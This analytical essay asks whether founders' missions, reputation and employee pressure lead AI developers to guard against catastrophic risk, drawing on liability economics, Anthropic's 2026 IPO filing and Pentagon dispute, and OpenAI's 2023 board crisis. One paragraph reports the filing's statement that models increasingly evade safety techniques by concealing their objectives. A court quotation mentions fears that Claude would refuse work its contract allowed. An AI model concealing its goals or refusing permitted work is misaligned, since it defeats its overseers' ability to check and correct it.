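# Mission, reputation and employee pressure as limits on AI companies' risk-taking

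## Why companies pay for only part of the risk they create

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several of their leaders say AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm too large for any company to compensate for, up to human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

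Almost all of the loss from such a disaster would fall on people outside the company that caused it. A company that pursues only profit therefore has too little reason to prevent one, and the usual answer is that governments should give it more reason through regulation and the courts. But some of the people who run companies have other motives. A founder may care what happens to strangers. A company may also want to protect its reputation, and its researchers may object to a risky plan or quit over it. How much these pressures matter depends first on how much of the risk a company would ignore without them.

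### Externality and internalization

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and who aren't compensated. The textbook case is factory smoke, which harms the neighbors but costs the factory nothing. Internalization is the extent to which a company counts harm to others as a cost when it makes decisions. It is often partial. For example, a fine equal to half the damage makes the factory internalize half of it.

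Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could make safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm more likely and so hurt the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing presents every harm it lists as a possible loss to Anthropic and doesn't describe the harm its products could do to everyone else. This description is fair, but it is weak evidence about the company because a prospectus exists to inform investors. In the same filing, the founders call Anthropic "deeply values-driven" and write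 that they started it in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability law makes companies pay for much of the harm they cause in ordinary accidents. A company that must pay for the damage it does will spend a dollar on safety whenever that saves more than a dollar of expected damages. This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why such a party has less reason to spend on safety. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

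In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident with losses L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the party must pay for any accident, however careful it was. But if its assets, y, are less than L and it is risk-neutral, it will minimize x + p(x)y instead, so the size of L doesn't affect its choice. Shavell proved that such a party takes no care when its assets are low enough, and that above that level its care rises with its assets. It will also take up dangerous activities too readily. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

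The problem is milder under a negligence rule. A party that takes due care owes nothing, so it may choose to take that care even if its assets fall somewhat short of the loss it could cause. The rule requires a standard of due care that courts can apply, and such a standard is hard to write for a technology that changes every few months.

A frontier developer is far richer than Shavell's utility. Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 19, 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even so, a disaster can cause more harm than any company can pay for. Shavell (2005) analyzed one remedy, a minimum asset requirement that keeps out parties too poor to pay for the harm they might do. If that harm were $20 trillion, no company would qualify. Apple, the most valuable listed company that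 November, was worth $5.1 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Insurance does not fill the gap, partly because buyers have little reason to insure fully. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne, so Shavell expected such parties to buy too little cover or none. Insurers also limit what they sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market, a thousandth of a $20 trillion loss. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are the forms that many AI catastrophes would take. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and so has an interest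 in the subject, but Anthropic gave investors much the same assessment. It said in its filing, quoted by Nolan, that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Sellers noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market is also shrinking.

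In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and use up any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. The most extreme disasters would leave no courts either, and Weil remarked in an online discussion that liability does little good when "no one is alive to sue or be sued".

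Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would be impossible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, so that companies pay for some of that harm in advance. In a post for LawAI, he concedes that this would fail for any danger that is unlikely to give a warning first, since courts would probably have no smaller cases in which to award the damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that governments could not cover the losses from an existential disaster either, because they too would be judgment proof.

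Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is probably not the main distortion in the industry. The largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion judgment, and some startups could perhaps raise the money. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover about that much, so the argument holds only for accidents up to roughly that size. For a loss a thousand times larger, Shavell's problem applies in full, even to the largest companies.

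### The assumption of self-interest

The standard account treats this as a market failure in which companies pursue profit and much of the harm falls on others, so the state should step in. The standard reply is government failure. Officials pursue votes, budgets and careers, know less than the companies they oversee, and face lobbying from them, so intervention may do little or make things worse. The two accounts disagree about who should manage AI risk, but both assume that actors are self-interested. Trout lists self-interest, along with perfect information and working courts, among the idealized conditions under which scholars prove that liability produces the right amount of care.

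Trout also gives a reason to doubt the judgment-proof model. The model assumes that a party cares only about the money it has now, and leaves out future profits and everything people value besides money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. Trout's gut answer is no, which seems a reasonable guess. But motives other than present wealth do not necessarily favor safety. Trout next points to the race for market share, and to leaders who believe that the winner will decide humanity's fate.

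If some companies care about harm to others, they will take some precautions before the law requires them, leaving less for regulation to correct. This helps most where governments are slow or poorly informed. It also makes the amount of safety depend on how much particular people care and whether they have the power to act on it. An externality remains, because a company that counts half of the harm to others still ignores the other half, and its concern does not restrain a careless rival.

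### A decision rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. A company buys a safety measure if

cost < Δp × (V + α(H − V))

Here Δp is how much the measure cuts the probability of disaster, H is the total loss in the disaster, and V is the value of the company, which is the most it can lose. H − V is the loss to everyone else. The weight α, from 0 to 1, is how much the decision-maker counts a dollar lost by others relative to a dollar lost by the company. At α = 0 the right-hand side is Δp × V, as it is for Shavell's judgment-proof party. At α = 1 it is Δp × H, the value of the measure to society.

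The figures in this example are illustrative, except for the company's value, which matches Anthropic's at the offer price. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. Society gains 0.001 × $20 trillion, or $20 billion, which is ten times the cost. A purely selfish company worth $1.5 trillion gains only 0.001 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, so it declines. The company would bear 7.5% of the loss from the disaster, and it would have to bear 10% to break even on the measure.

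The company will buy the measure only if its concern for others adds the missing $0.5 billion. The loss to others is $18.5 trillion, and 0.001 of that is $18.5 billion, so the company buys once α, the value it places on a stranger's dollar relative to its own, exceeds 0.5/18.5, or about 2.7%.

The result is sensitive to the company's value. The table shows the same measure for the same disaster at four valuations of Anthropic: Trout's figure for early 2025, the value at the offer price, and the closing value and midday peak that ABC News reported for the first day of trading.

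| Value of the company (V) | Gain to a purely selfish company | Weight on others (α) needed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.06 billion | 9.7% |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | 2.7% |
| $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | 1.4% |
| $2.01 trillion | $2.01 billion | none |

For a few hours in November, then, Anthropic would have found this measure barely worth buying if it had considered only its own interests. As a company grows, it has more to lose, which makes it more careful in this one respect.

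Cost matters more. If a measure with the same effect cost $10 billion, its benefit to society would still be twice its cost, but the $1.5 trillion company would need an α of about 46% to buy it. A company with a little concern for others will therefore buy cheap precautions but skip most of the expensive ones. A larger disaster lowers the α needed. If H were $200 trillion, an α of 0.25% would be enough for the original $2 billion measure. Even faint concern has a large effect when the stakes are this high, provided that the decision-maker believes they are.

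The rule simplifies in several ways, most of which make the company look more careful than it would be. V is the most the company can lose, and its owners stand to lose less if a government would bail it out or nobody could trace the disaster to it. Managers may give the loss even less weight, because they hold their posts for a few years and are judged on quarterly results. The rule also leaves out that owners and staff would lose their own lives in an extinction, but including this changes little. Ten thousand lives at $10 million each come to $100 billion, which raises the selfish gain from $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion.

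The $2 billion could come from delay rather than laboratory spending, since delay is often the main cost of safety. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may postpone, restrict or cancel a model's release if testing shows that more work is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. The delay costs more if a rival releases a model in the meantime. Anthropic's filing also ties its success to having the best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sees a basic tension between this and the company's safety commitments.

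### Three sources of extra care

The company in the example is $0.5 billion short of buying the measure. Real concern for others closes the gap by raising α. The relevant α is that of whoever makes the decision, so ownership and corporate law matter as well as character. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' money, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form gives directors room for an α above zero but does not set its size. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires such companies to issue periodic statements on how they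 have served those they affect, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's statements describe effort rather than results.

Reputation limits risk-taking even if a company doesn't care about others, because it raises the company's own expected loss. Customers, staff and officials may give a company better terms because they trust it, and the extra yearly profit is its reputation premium. If skipping the measure puts more than $0.5 billion of expected future profit at risk, the selfish company buys it. That extra loss has to come from events the company would survive, such as a minor accident or a leaked memo about a broken promise. The $20 trillion disaster can't add to it, because the company would already lose all of V, which includes the premium.

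Staff pressure lowers the net cost of a safety measure by making it expensive to skip. Researchers who think their employer is reckless may demand more pay, refuse some projects or leave, and others may turn down its job offers. Leaving is easy in California, where non-compete clauses are void. Trout mentions this in explaining why so much of a young AI company's value can be lost when employees leave. If skipping the measure would cost $0.5 billion in hiring and lost work, its net cost is only $1.5 billion, exactly what the measure is worth to the selfish company.

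The effects of mission, reputation and employee pressure add together. In the example, an α of 1% contributes $185 million, so reputation and employee pressure need to contribute only the other $315 million. These two also overlap, since a bad reputation makes hiring harder and a researcher who quits in public damages the company's reputation.

### When nobody is watching

A chief executive who fears bad headlines may adopt the same safety measure as one who fears for humanity, and the public is equally safe. Concern for reputation may even be steadier than concern for others, because a company can change its leaders while its customers still want a supplier they trust. But unlike concern for others, it limits a company's risk-taking only in decisions that outsiders might find out about.

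Shavell described a close parallel in insurance. If an insurer can check a customer's precautions, it will tie the premium to them, and the customer will take proper care. Otherwise, insurance weakens the customer's motive to take care, because the insurer will pay for an accident regardless. Safety equipment is easy to verify, but how well a utility trains its nuclear operators is much harder to judge from outside, so the utility has less incentive to train them well. Customers and officials who reward an AI company for being careful are in the insurer's position. They can see whether the company published test results, but they can hardly see how hard its staff looked for problems or how it uses a new model internally before release.

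Companies and governments have made some of this easier to check. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can hold the company to this policy, though the company usually writes it and reports on its own compliance. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires third-party safety audits of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill, as Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). A company that is already careful has a selfish reason to want audits, because they let it prove that it is careful.

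Employees see more of what a company does than customers do, so staff pressure is harder to evade than reputational pressure. But employees may be seeing less than they used to. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. In the filing that Nolan read, the company warned that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as a result. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

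## Founders who care about the outcome

In a young company, the α that matters is often the founder's. Founders choose the first investors and staff, set the strategy, and sometimes keep enough votes to overrule everyone else. Economists have argued for half a century about whether people with that much control should use it for anything but profit.

### Whose money pays for caution

Milton Friedman thought managers should leave ethics to shareholders. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay for The New York Times Magazine, he pointed out that a hired manager works for the shareholders. If the manager cuts pollution beyond what the law requires and what helps the company, then shareholders, customers or workers pay for it. In effect the manager has taxed these people and decided how to spend the proceeds, which Friedman considered a job for elected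 governments. Shareholders who care about pollution can give away their own dividends. Friedman made an exception for an owner who runs a business alone, because he spends only his own money. He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and give its managers a goal other than profit.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agreed with Friedman that companies should leave charitable giving to shareholders, who can give just as well themselves. But they argued that leaving ethical concerns to shareholders works only if they can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings would probably achieve more if Walmart stopped selling high-capacity gun magazines than if they gave the profits to gun-control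 campaigns. Hart and Zingales concluded that managers should serve shareholders' welfare, including what shareholders want for other people, and suggested letting shareholders vote on company policy. They also warned of "amoral drift", in which a bidder who cares only about profit can take over a cleaner company because each small shareholder accepts the higher price, knowing that one refusal won't stop the sale.

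An AI catastrophe is an extreme case of their argument, since no dividend could make up for what people had lost. Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money still applies, however, because other shareholders would pay most of the cost of a founder's caution. The $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example needed an α of 2.7% to buy its $2 billion measure, which cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that one founder with a $20 billion stake has the deciding vote. The founder's share of the cost is $26.7 million, and the lower chance of losing the stake is worth $20 million, which leaves a personal loss of $6.7 million. Everyone else, including the other shareholders, has a net gain of about $18 billion, so the founder needs an α of only 0.04% to choose the measure.

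A founder who badly wants to be first can also be reckless, taking a gamble that is bad for the company's shareholders while bearing only a little over 1% of their loss.

### Missions and pay

A founder's values also affect what the company pays for work. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models an employer who can't observe a worker's effort, e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus, b, for it. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, so the worker chooses e = b + θ. If π is larger than θ and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best choice is a bonus of (π − θ)/2, which leads to effort of (π + θ)/2, so a worker who cares more about the mission gets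 a smaller bonus and works harder.

Suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer (π = 0.8, with all amounts in millions of dollars). A worker who is indifferent to the mission is offered a $400,000 bonus for success and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who personally values success at $400,000 is offered a $200,000 bonus and succeeds 60% of the time. Before fixed wages, the employer's expected profit is $160,000 from the indifferent worker and $360,000 from the committed one.

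Employers and workers with the same mission therefore have good reason to find each other, and a mission is valuable even to an owner who doesn't believe in it. If the employer drops the mission after hiring, workers lose the satisfaction it gave them and the employer loses $200,000 of expected profit per worker. But the mission doesn't have to be safety, since the model applies just as well to a researcher who longs to build the first superhuman AI, whatever the danger.

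### Three founding aims

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When they sold it to Google in 2014, for a reported $650 million, they asked that Google keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and that an ethics board oversee the most advanced AI. Google never published the board's membership. Elon Musk hosted a meeting about the board at SpaceX in 2015 and, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, concluded that the board was worthless. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence within Google. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates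 international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

DeepMind's founders may have cared as much about the outcome in 2025 as in 2014, but once they had sold their shares, Google's α was the one that mattered.

Sam Altman, Musk and a group of researchers started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Companies don't ordinarily promise to help a competitor. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most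 economically valuable work.

OpenAI gave up nothing when it made this promise, but keeping it could mean giving up nearly everything. The company also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and it has never stood aside for one.

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice president of research. They left over the company's direction and leadership and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders believed that serious safety research requires access to the most capable models. Such models are expensive, so the company would have to sell products. The founders also hoped that a careful company at the frontier would push its rivals to raise their standards.

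### What caution has cost

The profit founders give up is better evidence of what they want than a charter is. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for almost nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little profit.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Claude followed in March 2023. An earlier launch might have won Anthropic much of the consumer market, though it was a small company with little computing power and could have struggled to serve that many users.

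In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at breaking into software, according to the website anintent, which cites Fortune. Anthropic gave selected organizations access first so they could find and fix their own security weaknesses. This delayed sales, but a purely selfish company might have done the same, because customers and governments would have blamed it for any break-ins.

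Anthropic has also turned customers away. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. His stated reason was national security. But the ban also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models.

The largest sum is so far only a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that this 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price in November 2026. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. A month before the listing, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the founders' entire stake at about $99 billion. Anthropic told investors that the pledge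 is voluntary and revocable, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, noted that its value depends on the share price. If the founders keep the pledge, they will still have about $28 billion at the offer price, or an average of $4 billion each.

The pledge is better evidence of generosity than of caution, because people who intend to give away a fortune still want it to be large. If a delayed release cut the share price by 1%, the seven founders would lose $1.4 billion, $1.1 billion of which would come out of their gifts. They would be doing what Friedman recommended, making money at work and doing good with it afterward, so Hart and Zingales's reply applies to them. The $112 billion could pay for a great deal of medicine or safety research, but it is only about half a percent of the $20 trillion loss in the example. The pledge does weaken one motive for recklessness, since a founder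 who keeps only a fifth of each extra dollar would gain less personally from a gamble.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive refusal involved the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

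In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said in a public statement that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Amodei also told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would do very little to protect people from such surveillance.

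Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Congress had created that designation to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense.

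Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. It had reason to estimate high, because a larger loss helped its case in court. But more than a hundred corporate clients were worried enough to contact the company about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

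Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation unlawful and arbitrary. The department had said it feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. By August its lawyers had largely abandoned that argument, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Lin also cited an email that Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, sent Amodei the day after Hegseth finalized the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against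 some agencies, and she left the department free to choose other suppliers.

Anthropic has done worse in Washington's federal appeals court, which in April refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The judges called the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they ruled two to one for the Pentagon, allowing it to remove Claude from its systems and bar the model from defense work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed.

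Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse based the prediction on the court's reversal of similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

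Anthropic has since lost much of its military business. The department announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The wider damage was smaller than the company had feared, as its November valuation shows, though Lin's injunction had protected it from March onward. Amodei couldn't have counted on that in February. He refused after Hegseth had spelled out the threat, and a company that cared only about profit would hardly have risked billions of dollars for two clauses it could not enforce. Many consumers took Anthropic's side after the refusal, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position. This support may have offset some of the losses, but nobody could have been sure of it beforehand.

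Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is good evidence that its leaders will give up business for a principle, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Both uses differ from the risk of losing control of AI. Mass surveillance is something people do with an AI that obeys them. The objection to autonomous weapons comes closer, because it concerns unreliable models, but the harm Anthropic described was soldiers and civilians dying by mistake. Anthropic gave up a customer and kept training, but to reduce the risk of losing control, a company may have to delay or stop training a more capable model while its rivals continue.

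The refusal may not have prevented the two uses either. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement ruled out the same uses, but Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater".

### Is the concern for safety marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI companies warn about their products to advertise them, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a great deal of publicity from models they described as too dangerous to release.

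The founders worried about AI's dangers before they had products to sell. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2016, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. He was already interested in doing good as a doctoral student. According to Pollard, his co-founder Jared Kaplan told an audience in 2025 that the two of them had discussed which charities do the most good while they were both working on their doctorates.

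Founders' early sincerity doesn't guarantee how they will act later, and money can change people. Marketing probably explains some of how AI companies talk about danger, but it doesn't explain two of Anthropic's decisions. If safety were only marketing, companies would be careful where caution is cheap and visible, and would give way where it is expensive. Google's retreat from its weapons pledge fits this pattern. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon fits poorly because it was so expensive. Its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 fits worst, because the public didn't know the model existed and so couldn't be impressed.

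### Did careful founders make the race worse?

A more serious objection is that the founders meant what they said and did harm anyway. Each group decided that the existing leaders couldn't be trusted and started another competitor. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that people would almost certainly build advanced AI regardless, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders then founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Altman said that year that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, may have done more than anyone to speed up AI's development. Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped DeepMind find funding.

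Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) how well-meaning people can produce such a result. Suppose that ten people with the same values each consider starting an AI company and could do so alone, that doing so would be harmful, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one will start a company is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The person who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, and people convinced of their own virtue make that mistake more easily.

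The founders answer that AI was coming anyway and that it is better for them to build it than for a less careful rival to do so. Anthropic can point to some good effects. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. Its founders were also building frontier models before they left OpenAI, so the split moved some of that work rather than creating it. But the new company attracted money and staff that OpenAI would not have had, and its policy on advancing capabilities has changed. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had released Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By 2026 it was telling investors that its success depended on having the best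 models.

The objection is strongest against OpenAI. Its founders wanted to avoid a dangerous race, but the company's release of ChatGPT started the commercial rush of 2023. Anthropic joined a race that others had begun, but it now helps set the pace.

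## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

Altman testified in 2026 that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). They gave control to a charity, which has no shareholders and must by law pursue its stated purpose. The charity still controls OpenAI after two changes of structure and tens of billions of dollars of outside investment. Its directors dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, the only time they have used their greatest power, but he returned within days.

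### The capped-profit company

As a pure charity, OpenAI could raise money only from donors. It collected about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions for computers and staff, so they set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity.

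Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, according to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 1,000 times the investment after 13 years.

The charity was last in line for profits, according to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* by the research firm Sacra. The earliest investors and employees came first. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, would then get most of the profits until it had recovered that sum, and a share after that until it reached its cap. The charity would get whatever was left once everyone had reached their caps.

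A cap on returns can make investors more cautious. Suppose a first-round investor prefers whichever plan pays more on average. A careful plan will certainly return 100 times the investment, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 1,000 times or nothing. The reckless plan returns an average of 500 times the investment without a cap but only 50 times with a cap of 100, so the cap leads the investor to prefer the careful plan. But this works only near the cap, and an investor who has so far made five times the investment wants growth as much as any other shareholder does.

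The charity's board therefore needed power as well. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of the directors could remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

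### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left in 2023 and the board didn't replace them. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever later testified that he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman and was waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo.

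On Friday, November 17, these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. Microsoft had almost no warning. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned the same day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run both companies. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended almost at once. On Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

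By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever also signed, and he testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

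Others were already preparing for OpenAI to collapse. Venture capital firms considered suing, customers approached rival AI companies, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

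The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The old directors won some concessions. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### Why the directors dismissed him

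The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This contradicts press reports from the time that a research breakthrough called Q* had alarmed the board. However, the board that hired WilmerHale was formed in the deal that brought Altman back, and the public never saw a full report.

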